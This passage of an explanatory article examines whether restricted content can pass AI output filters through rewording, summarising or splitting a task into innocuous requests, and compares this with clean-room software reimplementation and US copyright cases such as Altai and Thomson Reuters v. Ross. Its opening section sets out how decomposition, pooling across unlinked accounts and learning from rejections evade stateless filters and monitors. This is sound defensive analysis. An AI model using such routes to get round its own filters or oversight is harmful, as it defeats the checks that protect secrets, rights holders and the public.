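# Can restricted AI outputs be carried past filters in harmless-looking steps?

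## What output filters restrict and how content can pass around them

Companies that run AI language models as a service usually put automatic checks around them. A *model call* is one request, sent by a user or a program acting for the user, together with the model's answer. An *output filter* is a check that can block the answer before the user receives it if it contains something the company will not supply, such as the text of a copyrighted song or a stranger's home address. The filter checks one answer at a time, but the user can make many calls and do anything with the answers afterwards. Whether restricted content can get out through several calls that each look harmless depends on what kind of restriction the filter enforces and how much of the traffic it checks.

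### What a filter reads

Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a page of developer documentation for Claude models, describes a filter in current use. Classifiers, which are separate models trained to sort text into permitted and forbidden, can decline a request before any answer appears or cut the answer off partway. The developer then receives a refusal, usually with a label such as "cyber" or "bio". When a classifier cuts an answer off, the first part has already gone out. The page tells developers to discard that part, but this is only advice. Claude models also refuse some requests themselves, in ordinary prose, and Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* lists those refusals separately from the classifiers'. A tester has to keep the two apart, because if the model itself refused every request, a useless filter would appear to work perfectly.

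Some filters check only the answer, while others check it together with the request. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compared two such systems at Anthropic by having people try to break them. The older system used one classifier for requests and another for answers in isolation, and testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in about 695,000 queries. The newer system used a single classifier that checks each answer together with its request, and testers found 2 in about 226,000 queries, a little under half the rate. A rate based on two findings is uncertain, but a decrease makes sense because an answer can look harmless alone and have a clear meaning when read with the question.

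Both designs are *stateless checks*, which use only the current call. Most large services rely on such checks, according to *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). A *stateful monitor* also uses earlier calls. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) describes a defender who keeps a buffer of one account's past requests and answers. The monitor in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) compares traffic from many accounts.

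In practice, a stateless check can sometimes read earlier turns of a conversation. Anthropic's programming interface does not remember conversations by default, so the developer's program sends the whole history with each request. A stateless check on the tenth turn can therefore read the previous nine, provided the caller sent them. If the caller starts a new conversation, the check can read only the new request.

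### Three routes around a filter

*Rewording* puts the same content into other words, for example by paraphrase or translation. *Summarising and expanding* uses one call to shrink the content to a short description and another to build a full text from that description. (Clean-room software development works similarly. One team writes a specification of an existing program, and a second team that has never seen the code writes a new program from the specification.) *Splitting*, which researchers call *decomposition*, replaces a task the service would refuse with several requests it allows, and the user assembles the answers.

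An *intermediate description* is anything passed between two calls, such as a summary or a partial answer. It matters if it still conveys what the filter was meant to block.

### Form and substance

A *restriction on form* bans particular wording or expression, while a *restriction on substance* bans a piece of information or a capability, however it is worded. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023) drew this contrast in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* while developing a mathematical guarantee against copying. They note that a model that leaks a patient's diagnosis violates the patient's privacy "no matter how the information is expressed", whereas in copyright the form of the expression is crucial. The US Copyright Act excludes from protection any "idea, procedure, process, system, method of operation, concept, principle, or discovery" that a work contains. Elkin-Koren, Hacohen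 and colleagues (2023), in *Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?*, likewise write that privacy "protects content and not expression".

Suppose a service may discuss a copyrighted poem about a lighthouse keeper but may not reproduce its text. A user asks for a summary and learns that the keeper tends the lamp for forty years and leaves it dark on the last night. The summary contains none of the poem's lines or rhymes. If a second call turns the summary back into verse, the result is a different poem on the same theme, which copyright allows anyone to write. A model that had memorised the original might recite it when given the theme, but the original wording would then appear in the final answer, where a filter that compares texts could find it.

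Suppose a company's internal assistant has access to the launch date of a new kettle, 14 March, which nobody outside the team may learn in advance. If someone outside the team asks for the date and the assistant answers "Pi Day", a filter that searches for "14 March" finds nothing, but the user learns the exact date. Summarising can also fail to protect the secret, because a one-line summary of a twenty-page launch plan can leave out the prices and the advertising and still reveal the date.

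Splitting threatens both restrictions, but the one on the date is more vulnerable. Someone can obtain a poem one line at a time and put the lines together, but that takes as many answers as there are lines. For the date, four yes-or-no answers are enough to identify one month of twelve, since they distinguish 2⁴ = 16 possibilities, and nine are enough to identify one day of 365, since 2⁹ = 512. Vyas and colleagues note more generally that leaking a few bits (a bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer) can seriously breach privacy, while copyright infringement requires some minimum amount of copied material.

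| Route | Poem: restriction on form | Launch date: restriction on substance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rewording | A loose retelling is free; a close paraphrase may not be | The date survives whole |
| Summarising and expanding | The protected lines drop out | The date survives if the summary includes it |
| Splitting | The text survives if the user collects enough of it | A handful of small answers is enough |

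The table's wording is "may not be" because *form* in copyright covers more than an exact string of words. *Great Disappearance Acts Generative Search and Shadow Banning* (2026) cites US decisions from 1987 and 1991 for the point that a paraphrase can infringe, so someone who reworked the lighthouse poem image by image could infringe without repeating a line. How far protection extends beyond the exact wording varies from work to work. A news article that mainly conveys facts is protected only against verbatim copying, according to *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026).

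Commercial filters already come in both kinds. Microsoft sells a check that flags known text, such as song lyrics and recipes, in a model's output. Its content filter can also detect personal information in answers, which is a restriction on substance. Business secrets often lack the recognisable pattern that phone numbers have, so *PolicyGuard* (Park, Kim and Shim, 2026) uses a language model to detect them. Before a programmer's prompt reaches a coding assistant's model, the system checks it against a policy written in plain prose. The policy covers things like unreleased product details, which a search for fixed patterns would miss. A filter for the kettle's launch date would also need to interpret meaning.

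Confusing restrictions on wording with restrictions on information causes problems in both directions. Elkin-Koren and colleagues object to copyright tests borrowed from privacy research because such tests hold back ideas and facts that the law encourages people to reuse. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) replies that reducing all of copyright to a formula is a straw man, and that since no formula fits the law, "we must choose how to err". That is a fair answer for copyright, where erring on the strict side prevents some lawful reuse. It doesn't help someone who guards a secret date with a text-matching filter, which blocks one way of writing the date and lets the others through.

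Some restrictions on exact wording also protect part of the content. Anthropic's filter declines requests to reproduce a model's internal reasoning word for word, and the documentation offers developers a summary instead. But Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* lists attempts to extract even the summarised reasoning among the things its safeguards block. It classes them as distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Presumably the company wants to keep competitors from benefiting from the reasoning, which is still partly useful to them in summary.

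### Measuring a check

*Recall* is the share of harmful cases that a check catches, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless traffic that it flags or blocks. In the main test of *PolicyGuard*, the system blocked or held for review 355 of the 368 prompts that contained something it should have stopped, a recall of 96.5%. It wrongly blocked 17 of the 559 harmless prompts, a false-positive rate of 3.0%.

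Many checks produce a score, and the operator picks the threshold above which a case counts as flagged. Take two harmful cases with scores of 9 and 4, and three harmless ones with scores of 6, 2 and 1:

| Flag at or above | Harmful cases caught | Harmless cases flagged | Recall | False-positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 3 | 50% | 0% |
| 5 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 3 | 50% | 33% |
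| 3 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 3 | 100% | 33% |

*AUC*, short for "area under the curve", measures how well the scores separate harmful cases from harmless ones without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a random harmful case scores above a random harmless one. Here the harmful case scores higher in five of the six possible pairs (the exception is the harmful case that scored 4 against the harmless one that scored 6), so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A perfect check has an AUC of 1, and random guessing has an AUC of 0.5.

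A small difference in AUC can mean a large difference in practice. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested monitors on synthetic transcripts in which a user splits a harmful goal into innocuous requests. A monitor that read one message at a time reached an AUC of 0.904, and one that read the whole conversation so far reached 0.960. With false positives capped at 10%, the first monitor missed about 22% of the harmful transcripts and the second missed about 4%.

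A 10% cap is also far looser than a public service could tolerate, because real misuse is rare. Imagine a million conversations of which 100 are harmful. The better monitor would catch about 96 of the 100 and flag up to 100,000 harmless ones, roughly a thousand false alarms for every real catch. Cunningham and colleagues report that their final system flagged 0.05% of Anthropic's real traffic, against 0.38% for its predecessor. Per million exchanges, that is 500 flags instead of 3,800. (Those are shares of all traffic, but nearly all traffic is harmless, so they come close to false-positive rates.)

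A recall figure also means little unless readers know what counts as one case. In their 2026 study of monitoring across accounts, Brown and colleagues count a campaign as caught when the monitor denies any one of its harmful requests. If a campaign includes five harmful requests and the monitor stops one, recall is 100% by campaign and 20% by request.

### Why a service cannot block every partial answer

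If a service refused every answer that could serve as a piece of a harmful task, it would also turn away ordinary users, who ask for the same pieces, as Sun and colleagues explain. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues recount a case in which fraudsters applied for remote jobs under false identities and had a model help with each stage, including the cover letters. An honest applicant who asks for a cover letter is making a *matched benign request*, meaning an ordinary user's request for the same thing requested in one step of a split task.

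Matched requests also occur in the kettle example. Someone piecing together the launch date might ask the assistant whether the company has hired a hall in March. A colleague arranging the catering will ask the same question, possibly in the same words. A better classifier would not help, because nothing in the text distinguishes the two requests, so the service can only answer both people or refuse both.

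Filters can block legitimate work. On its help page, Anthropic describes the safeguards on its Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 models as "intentionally broad" and says they catch a large fraction of biology queries that have both good and bad uses. It does not currently recommend those models for professional biology research. Many blocked users still get an answer from a less capable model, which reduces the disruption but does not eliminate it.

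Filters also block text that nobody meant to restrict. *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026) describes sending batches of encyclopedia summaries to six model providers, two of which refused some of them. One refused every request that contained 1,024 summaries but accepted smaller batches. Longer text gives a filter more chances to raise a false alarm. If a filter wrongly flagged one paragraph in a thousand, independently of the others, and a single flag stopped the request, it would stop about 64% of requests that were 1,024 paragraphs long. False alarms also become more likely when stateful monitors check longer histories.

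### What a defender has to settle, in order

The right filter depends on what the rule restricts. If only the wording of a text is restricted, as with a poem, summaries can be allowed and the filter should focus on comparing outputs with the original. Comparing texts achieves almost nothing when the rule restricts a fact, such as a date, however it is worded.

A filter may block a secret date every time it appears in full and still let through a yes or no answer about the month. Whether that matters depends on how few such answers are enough to reveal the date. A filter that checks each call separately cannot guarantee much about the total leak unless its limit on each answer accounts for the others.

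A monitor may have access to a single call, a conversation, or every request ever made from one account. Sun and colleagues use the term *linkable group* for the requests that a service can tie together, for example through accounts or timing.

*Pooling* is combining answers outside the service's view. The people who pool need not match the accounts in the log. One person may hold several accounts that the service cannot connect, and a single office account may serve a dozen people who never share their answers. Suppose three accounts each ask one small question about the kettle. The service's log would be the same whether three strangers each learned a harmless fact or one person combined the answers and learned the launch date.

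## How clean-room reimplementation is done

Software companies faced a version of this problem decades before language models, when they wanted to sell programs that did what a competitor's program did without copying its code. In clean-room reimplementation, two teams share only a specification. The method suits that aim because copyright doesn't protect a program's function, so the specification can describe it in full.

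### Two teams and a reviewer

The standard example is the BIOS of the IBM PC, about 8 kilobytes of code that started the machine and let other software use its hardware. To run the same programs, a rival computer needed a BIOS that behaved the same way. IBM accused several manufacturers, including Corona Data Systems and Eagle Computer, of copying its code, and they had to rewrite theirs. In July 1984 Phoenix Technologies announced that it would license a compatible BIOS written in a clean room. American Megatrends sold one too.

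At Phoenix, one team studied IBM's code and wrote a *functional specification*, which described what the code did as completely as possible without including any of it. For example, the team might write that when a program requests a keypress, the BIOS returns the character's code in a particular place. They would leave out which instructions do this and in what order.

A reviewer, typically a lawyer, then checks the specification for protected material. The Sedona Conference's *Commentary on the Use of Clean Rooms* (2025), guidance from a US legal research institute, calls the readers the "dirty team" and the reviewer the "monitor". If the monitor finds protected material, the dirty team reworks the specification until the monitor finds none. The second team, the "clean team", receives the specification only after it passes this check.

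The clean team must have had no exposure to the original. Phoenix emphasized that its programmer had never worked with Intel processors, the kind in IBM's machine. The Sedona Conference suggests screening candidates with questionnaires about their past jobs. The monitor can read the clean team's questions and the dirty team's replies before passing them on.

Throughout the project, both teams log the documents and products they consult and everything that passes between them. Participants sign assurances that they have followed the rules. A court that later examines the project will scrutinize any contact between the teams, so it is safest to limit contact and keep copies of all communications.

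Some projects described as clean-room do not maintain this separation. In October 1993 the trade newsletter Microprocessor Report described how the chip maker AMD had announced "clean room" code for its 486 processor, then revealed that the design team had had access to Intel's code for the earlier 386. AMD had believed it held rights to that code. When an appeals court ruled otherwise, the company had to begin a second clean-room effort.

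### What the new code can prove

Copyright forbids copying, but not independently writing the same thing. A clean room is a way of proving that the work was independent. No statute requires one, as the commenter farnz (2025) pointed out in *How to check copyright?* on the Linux news site LWN, but a company without one has to defend each similar passage separately. A second team can still copy through the specification if the reviewer misses something, so farnz goes too far in calling the process a guarantee against copying.

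*NEC v. Intel* (1989) was the first US trial in which the clean-room argument succeeded, although the clean-room code never replaced the disputed code. In 1984 the Japanese manufacturer NEC launched two processors, the V20 and V30, that could stand in for Intel's 8088 and 8086. Intel alleged that NEC had derived their microcode, the small program inside a processor that carries out each instruction, from Intel's. The charge was plausible because, according to Babbage's *Intel vs NEC* (2023), an NEC engineer who worked on the new microcode had earlier extracted and studied Intel's, and both versions handled a hardware bug in the same way. NEC argued that the hardware forced the similarities, while Intel pointed to similar errors in the two versions (Los Angeles Times, 1988).

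In 1986, NEC's lawyers feared defeat in court and commissioned replacement microcode. One engineer wrote a specification of how the hardware worked. Another, Gary Davidian, who had never seen Intel's microcode, wrote a new version from that specification. He had a software emulator of the chip and a set of tests the code had to pass, and he regularly sent questions to NEC in Tokyo. The contract allowed six months, but the work took 15 days.

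The new microcode also resembled Intel's, which helped NEC more than a replacement would have. If someone who has never seen Intel's microcode writes similar passages, the code's function probably requires them, so the same passages in NEC's version are weak evidence of copying. According to Babbage, the judge called Davidian's microcode "compelling evidence" and found no infringement. NEC kept selling chips with its original microcode.

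Tech Monitor reported when the hearings ended that Intel saw significant differences in the experiment's results where NEC saw close similarity. The clean-room code could not prove that NEC did not copy, because an NEC engineer had read Intel's code. It could only show that someone might have written the similar passages without reading Intel's code. The catalogue entry for the Computer History Museum's *Davidian, Gary oral history, part 1 of 2* therefore overstates the result when it credits the clean-room code with proving that NEC did not copy. NEC also did not need the ruling on infringement to win, because the judge held that Intel had forfeited its copyright when licensees sold chips without copyright notices.

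In the part of *NEC Corp. v. Intel Corp.* (1989) on whether copyright covers microcode, Judge William Gray wrote that the alleged infringer should have to show that the code's function left few ways to write it. An independent version written from a specification is good evidence of this. The same reasoning applies to an output filter that compares texts, which might have flagged Davidian's microcode as a copy even though its author had never seen the original.

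### Copying in order to read

Someone still has to read the original program. Programs usually ship as machine code, so the reader has to *disassemble* it, or translate it back into instructions a person can follow. This involves making copies, and three US appeals cases dealt with whether those copies infringe copyright.

In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), the game publisher Accolade had disassembled three Sega games to learn how to make its own games run on Sega's Genesis console. The trial judge sided with Sega and remarked that Accolade could have "programmed in a 'clean room'", a passage that Microprocessor Report questioned. The judge overlooked the first half of the clean-room procedure, in which the dirty team may need to make the same copies Accolade did. The appeals court reversed the decision, holding that disassembly is fair use, meaning a use that copyright permits without the owner's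 consent, if it is the only way to reach a program's unprotected ideas and functions and there is a legitimate reason to seek them.

Accolade's finished games contained 20 to 25 bytes of Sega's code, out of 500,000 to 1,500,000 bytes per game, or at most 0.005%. That is negligible as copied expression, but those bytes made the console accept the game. A filter that measured how much text had been copied would have let them through, even though a filter meant to keep the unlocking code secret would have needed to block them above all.

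The same court went further in *Sony v. Connectix* (2000). Connectix sold software for playing PlayStation games on an ordinary computer. Its engineers tried to keep readers and writers apart, failed, and disassembled Sony's BIOS directly. The court still found fair use, in part because nobody could examine the unprotected parts of the BIOS without copying it. Like NEC, Connectix won even though its developers had seen the original code.

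*Atari v. Nintendo* (1992) shows a limit to that tolerance. Atari wanted its games to work on Nintendo's console, and the court agreed that reverse engineering for such a purpose could be fair use, as the legal website FindLaw explains. But it denied Atari that defence because Atari had also obtained Nintendo's source code under false pretences. Careful work by a later team cannot make up for the first team obtaining the material improperly.

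### What the procedure does not cure

A patent covers an invention even if someone else arrives at it independently, so a clean room is no defence against a patent claim. NEC's case was about copyright alone because NEC could already use Intel's patents under a 1976 cross-licence.

A contract can also forbid reverse engineering that copyright law allows. In *Bowers v. Baystate* (2003), a federal appeals court enforced such a ban in a software licence and held that the Copyright Act did not override it. If the first team accepted a licence with this kind of ban, it may be in breach as soon as it starts studying the program, even if the specification contains no protected expression.

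Trade secrets are more complicated, because clean rooms can protect against trade-secret claims, and that is the main use The Sedona Conference has in mind. They do so only if the specification leaves the secret out. Suppose the kettle from the earlier example heats water to 80 degrees, waits ninety seconds and then boils it, and the maker keeps this cycle secret. A competitor learns of it under a confidentiality agreement. Its engineers write the cycle into a specification, and a second team, which has never seen the maker's code, programs a new kettle. A copyright lawyer could approve that specification, since it contains none of the original code. A monitor looking for trade secrets would have to send it back, because the second team's kettle would use the secret even though its code was new. (If any customer could discover the cycle with a thermometer, the competitor could simply buy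 a kettle and measure it, provided no contract stood in the way.)

In a clean-room review for copyright, the reviewer removes expression and leaves function in, while a review for trade secrets has to remove the information itself, including any function that would reveal it.

### The same roles in model calls

The procedure translates readily into calls to a language model:

| Clean room | Model calls |
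| --- | --- |
| Dirty team, which studies the original | Reading model, which has the restricted content in its input |
| Functional specification | Intermediate description |
| Lawyer or monitor | Output filter |
| Clean team, which writes the new version | Writing model, which receives only the description |
| Logs and signed assurances | The service's record of calls |

The comparison holds best when the restriction is on form. If the writing model has never encountered the lighthouse poem, all its information about the poem comes from the description. A filter that lets the theme through and blocks the lines then serves the same purpose as the copyright lawyer. It is harder to decide how much of a work's structure a description may keep. Courts handle this by asking whether two works are substantially similar.

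But it is hard to establish that the model doing the writing has never seen the original. A programmer can attest to this in a questionnaire and a signed statement, whereas a model may have learned the original in training and have no reliable record of it. The Sedona Conference allows for AI tools in clean rooms on the assumption that they were not trained on the protected information. That assumption is especially doubtful for published software, which AI models are now also used to rewrite.

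The reviewers also differ in how much they see. A clean-room monitor can read every message that enters the clean room, including answers to follow-up questions like the ones Davidian sent to Tokyo, so in this respect it is closer to a stateful monitor than to an ordinary output filter. A stateless filter could approve fifty such answers one at a time without detecting that together they amounted to a full specification. And if a user takes the description to another company's model, the first company can't see the writing step.

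Reviewers also need to know what they are protecting. The Sedona Conference notes that an independent outsider may fail to recognise protected information, while an insider knows the technology better but may be biased towards the company. Output filters have the same problem as the outsider. A filter given only the rule that launch plans are confidential may miss "Pi Day", which a filter given the kettle's launch date could catch. But the date could then leak from the filter too.

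Everyone in an honest clean room wants the separation to work, since the company bears the loss if it fails, so it is safe to send a rejected specification back for another attempt. A user trying to get restricted content past a filter can instead use rejections to learn which descriptions get through. A service can limit retries, but ordinary users who trigger a false alarm also need to rephrase their requests. A filter also usually has no information about how the user obtained the text given to the reading model, and Atari lost its defence because of how it had obtained its source material.

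The comparison fails most seriously for restrictions on substance, because a clean room is designed to pass on what a program does. Phoenix's first team described everything IBM's BIOS did, and the second team used that specification to write a BIOS that did the same things. If the rule had forbidden anyone outside IBM to know how to make a compatible BIOS, the specification would have broken it before the second team wrote any code. A filter that checked the specification only for IBM's code would have missed the violation.

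The trade-secret version is a better model for such rules. The Sedona Conference describes a strict form in which every requirement in the specification must be traceable to public information or to know-how the company had already documented. This keeps secrets out because it limits the second team to what the company could have told it anyway. Under the same rule, the assistant that knows the kettle's launch date could tell outsiders what the company had already published about the kettle, but it could not confirm or deny a March launch.

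## Judging whether a description still carries protected expression

A lawyer reviewing a clean-room specification must decide whether a description keeps too much of the original. US courts decide the same question using several tests that came from disputes over phone books, plays and software, and have begun applying those tests to AI systems. These tests all concern restrictions on form, so they would not help someone trying to keep the kettle's launch date secret.

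### Proving that someone copied

A copyright owner has to prove that they own a valid copyright and that the defendant copied original elements of the work. This test comes from *Feist v. Rural* (1991), a US Supreme Court case about two telephone directories. Feist's directory contained 1,309 listings that matched Rural's, including four fictitious entries that Rural had planted to catch copiers. The copying was clear, but Feist won because names and phone numbers are facts, and Rural had shown no creativity in listing them alphabetically.

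Owners rarely have such strong evidence, so they usually show that the defendant had *access*, meaning a reasonable opportunity to see the work, and that the two works are similar in ways that suggest copying. Similarities in unprotected details count at this stage, which is why Intel pointed to the errors its microcode shared with NEC's.

The owner must then show *substantial similarity*, meaning that the defendant took enough of the protected expression to infringe. Courts often ask how an ordinary member of the work's audience would see the two works. No fixed percentage of copying is safe. If a filter flags an answer because it resembles a known text, the resemblance is at most evidence of copying. It might lie entirely in unprotected facts, as it did in Feist's directory.

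### Where the idea ends

Judge Learned Hand described the main difficulty in *Nichols v. Universal Pictures* (1930), a dispute over two comedies about a marriage joining an Irish family and a Jewish one. One can retell a play in less and less detail until only the theme is left. At some point, the retelling stops using the author's expression and uses only ideas. Hand wrote that "nobody has ever been able to fix that boundary, and nobody ever can." He decided that the two comedies shared only a general theme and stock characters, which anyone may use.

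A summary of the lighthouse poem can fall anywhere in the same series, from the bare theme to a stanza-by-stanza account that keeps every image in order.

When an idea can be expressed in only a few ways, protecting the wording would give its author control of the idea, so courts refuse protection. This is the *merger* doctrine. In *Morrissey v. Procter & Gamble* (1967), the plaintiff had written sweepstakes rules, including an instruction to print one's name and address on a box top or a sheet of paper, and Procter & Gamble used almost the same sentence. The court refused protection because a few people could otherwise copyright every practical wording of such a rule and prevent everyone else from using it.

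Whether merger applies depends on how broadly a court states the idea. *Kregos v. Associated Press* (1991) concerned a form with nine statistics for comparing baseball pitchers. The court took the idea to be that past performance helps to predict a game, which many other selections of statistics could express, so it let the claim proceed. Had it defined the idea more narrowly, as those nine statistics predicting a game, there would have been only one way to express it.

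### Abstraction, filtration and comparison

These tests are hard to apply to software because so much of a program is functional. *Whelan v. Jaslow* (1986) treated a program's overall purpose as its idea and everything unnecessary to that purpose as expression, which gave programs broad protection. In *Computer Associates v. Altai* (1992), another appeals court rejected that approach as too crude and set out a three-step method.

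Altai had hired a programmer from Computer Associates who brought source code with him and used it for about 30% of one version of a component called OSCAR. Altai's managers found out when Computer Associates sued. They had eight other programmers rewrite the component from descriptions of what it had to do, without contact with the man who had copied the code. Altai accepted liability for the old version, and the appeal concerned the new one.

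A small invented program shows how the method works. It tells a gardener which plants need water and prints a comic verse about each of them, from a set of forty verses that the programmer wrote:

```
read the plant file
for each plant:
    days = days since last watering
    if the plant is in a pot: days = days * 2
    overdue = days - watering interval
sort plants, most overdue first
print the name and verse of each plant where overdue > 0
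```

A reader writes this specification: "Read the garden shop's plant file. Count the days since each plant's last watering, and count double for plants in pots. If the count exceeds the plant's interval, the plant is overdue. List overdue plants, most overdue first, each with a short comic verse."

In *abstraction*, the court divides the original program into levels, from individual instructions up to the program's general purpose. In *filtration*, it removes whatever copyright doesn't protect at each level, including ideas, choices dictated by efficiency or outside requirements, and material in the public domain.

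| Level | In the watering program | What filtration leaves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | Tells a gardener which plants to water | Nothing, since this is an idea |
| Method | Compares the days since watering with an interval, doubling them for pots | Nothing, since this is a process |
| Structure | Reads, calculates, sorts, prints | Nothing, since the task dictates the order |
| File format | Uses the columns in the shop's file | Nothing, since compatibility requires them |
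| Instructions | Subtracts dates and sorts a list | Very little, since these are standard routines |
| Verses | Forty comic verses | The verses |

In *comparison*, the court looks in the second program for what is left after filtration and asks how important it is. Suppose a second programmer works from the specification and writes forty new verses. For a potted fern with a six-day interval, last watered four days ago, both programs calculate 2 × 4 − 6 = 2 days overdue and put the fern in the same place on the list. The court ignores these similarities because filtration has removed them. If the reader had attached the original verses to the specification and the second program printed them, it would infringe. The case is harder if the specification describes each verse joke by joke. The second programmer might then write verses with new words but the same jokes in the same order, and a court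 would have to decide where they fall in Hand's series.

The steps have to come in that order because someone who compared the two watering programs in full would find the same file, formula and sorting in both, and might conclude that one was a copy.

In Altai's case, the comparison left only a few similar lists and short routines, which were too minor to count, so the new version did not infringe. The trial judge had assumed for the analysis that Altai had access to the original code, so the company won because of what the new version contained, without having to prove that its programmers had not been exposed to the original. The comparison required a technical judgement about what was standard or unavoidable, and the trial judge had appointed an expert to help make it.

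### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, protected text reached an AI system through memos that another company wrote. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write *headnotes*, short statements of the points of law in a court decision. Anyone may copy the decisions themselves. In the appeal ruling, Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves (2026) describes the editors' guidelines. A headnote should be at most 800 characters where possible and generally follow the court's language, but it must make sense to someone who has not read the decision.

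The startup Ross was building a search engine to answer legal questions with passages from about ten million decisions. According to the law firm Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model on Copyrighted Content Is Fair Use*, Thomson Reuters had refused Ross a licence, and Ross used a company called LegalEase Solutions to get around the refusal. LegalEase and a subcontractor produced about 25,000 training memos, each with a legal question and four to six passages from decisions, labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant. The writers based thousands of the questions on Westlaw headnotes, which offered "an easy way" to frame them. The "great" passage was most often the one Westlaw had linked to the headnote.

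The finished search engine showed users only passages from public decisions, so a filter that checked its answers would have had no reason to block them. The copying was in the memos, which users never saw.

Judge Stephanos Bibas, an appeals judge sitting in the trial court, had decided in 2023 that a jury should hear the case. In February 2025 he reversed himself on most points. His opinion for the District of Delaware reduces the dispute over copying to whether the memo questions came from the headnotes or from the decisions. An invented example shows how a judge can tell:

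| Text | Wording |
| --- | --- |
| Decision | One who keeps a shop must answer for the injury of a customer who slips on a wet floor of which no sign gave warning. |
| Headnote | A shopkeeper is liable when a customer falls on an unmarked wet floor. |
| Memo question | Is a shopkeeper liable when a customer falls on an unmarked wet floor? |

The question uses all thirteen words of the headnote. Apart from small words such as "a" and "on", it shares only "customer", "wet" and "floor" with the decision, so its writer almost certainly worked from the headnote.

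Ross's own expert had identified 2,830 headnotes for which the memo questions closely resembled the headnote and differed significantly from the decision. Bibas reviewed them and found 2,243 for which no reasonable juror could deny copying. The law firm FKKS quotes his reasoning that a question that looks "more like a headnote than it does like the underlying judicial opinion" is strong circumstantial evidence of copying. He needed no expert to find substantial similarity because he was an ordinary user of headnotes. He left the other headnotes for trial, as the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) notes.

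Ross argued that the headnotes were not original enough for copyright. Bibas compared an editor to a sculptor, who shows creativity by "chiseling away the surrounding mass", and applied this even to headnotes that quote a decision word for word. On that view, choosing what matters in a long text is a form of expression. A summary of a public-domain text can therefore have its own copyright, and a description that copies the summary can infringe it even though anyone may copy the original.

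Ross appealed to the Third Circuit on originality and fair use. At the June 2026 hearing, its lawyer relied on *ASTM v. UpCodes*, a fair-use ruling the court had issued in April, and warned that the trial ruling brought into question "the core technology of the AI revolution" (Third Circuit, 2026, hearing transcript). On 29 September the court ruled for Thomson Reuters. Judge Montgomery-Reeves called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". By then Ross no longer contested that the memo writers had copied headnotes, or that it was responsible for what they did.

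The court agreed that the 2,243 headnotes were original, because someone had to decide which points of law mattered and how to state them. It was more cautious than Bibas about quotation. According to Markus Brinsa's commentary on the ruling, *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (2026), the judges did not decide whether a headnote that repeats a court's words exactly would be original, because none of the 2,243 was an exact quotation.

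Fair use depends on four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the market. Ross argued its purpose was new because it used headnotes only to train a system and never showed them to anyone. The court accepted that this was arguably a slight difference. But Westlaw used headnotes to help people find relevant law, and Ross used them to build a product that did the same, so the court considered the use "minimally transformative, at best".

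Ross also cited the cases on disassembling software, including *Sega v. Accolade*. The court distinguished them because the copying there was necessary to reach unprotected functions, and wrote, "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying." Ross could have written its questions from ten million free decisions, but it chose headnotes because they were quicker.

The nature of the work slightly favoured Ross, because the headnotes were published and largely factual. On the amount taken, Ross pointed out that it had used only 0.08% of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes. That would be about 22,000 headnotes, roughly ten times the number in the ruling. The court replied that each headnote was a complete work and that Ross had not needed any of them. Market harm also counted against Ross, which advertised against Westlaw and hoped to replace it. A case summary in Justia's *U.S. Court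 of Appeals for the Third Circuit* (2026) says the court found harm to the headnotes' value and to potential markets for them. Thomson Reuters had used headnotes to train an AI search function.

The judges also considered how Ross had sought access to Westlaw. In a footnote that Brinsa describes, they recount that Ross tried to get in with an investor's credentials and that an employee made an enquiry while posing as a solo practitioner. They wrote that this behaviour weighed against Ross, to whatever extent good faith still matters in fair use.

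After the ruling, Ross asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question", according to Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review*. *AI Copyright Case Heads to the Supreme Court* (Hamza Faisal, 2026) reports that the court refused on 2 December 2026 and that Ross plans to petition the Supreme Court.

### The argument over merger

Authors Alliance, a US group that represents authors who want their work to circulate widely, supported Ross in a brief to the appeals court, as did a group of legal technology companies, Next-Generation Legal Research and Technology Platforms (2025). Authors Alliance set out its main objection in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* (2025), a response to the trial ruling. It argued that a headnote consists of text copied from a decision and some basic paraphrase of facts. Because there are only a few accurate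 ways to state a point of law, it argued, the wording merges with the point and nobody can own the wording.

Bibas rejected merger because "there are many ways to express points of law from judicial opinions." Authors Alliance says this misunderstands the doctrine, which applies whenever the ways of expressing an idea are limited. The objection has merit. Language almost always allows some variation, so merger would hardly ever apply if one alternative wording were enough to defeat it. Even the sweepstake rule in *Morrissey* had several possible wordings.

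The objection is weaker in this case, though, because of how the court selected the 2,243 headnotes. Bibas kept only those whose matching memo questions differed clearly from the decision. For each one, then, the judge who wrote the decision had stated the point one way, the Westlaw editor had stated it another way, and the memo writer had used the editor's wording. Merger looks stronger for a headnote as short as the one about the wet floor, because a lawyer has perhaps a dozen natural ways to state that rule precisely in one line, and many of them use the same key words.

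It also matters whether the idea is the point of law or the editor's selection of that point from a long decision. There are few ways to express the rule about wet floors, but if the idea is to help readers find their way around the decision, editors could choose different points and phrase them differently. The same problem arose in *Kregos*, and courts have no formula for it.

The appeals court upheld the copyright despite these arguments. Dave Hansen wrote in the full title of his response for Authors Alliance, *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), that the court "Gets Merger Wrong". For now, anyone building a service in the states that court covers has to assume that a carefully edited one-sentence summary can be protected.

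### Summaries written by AI models

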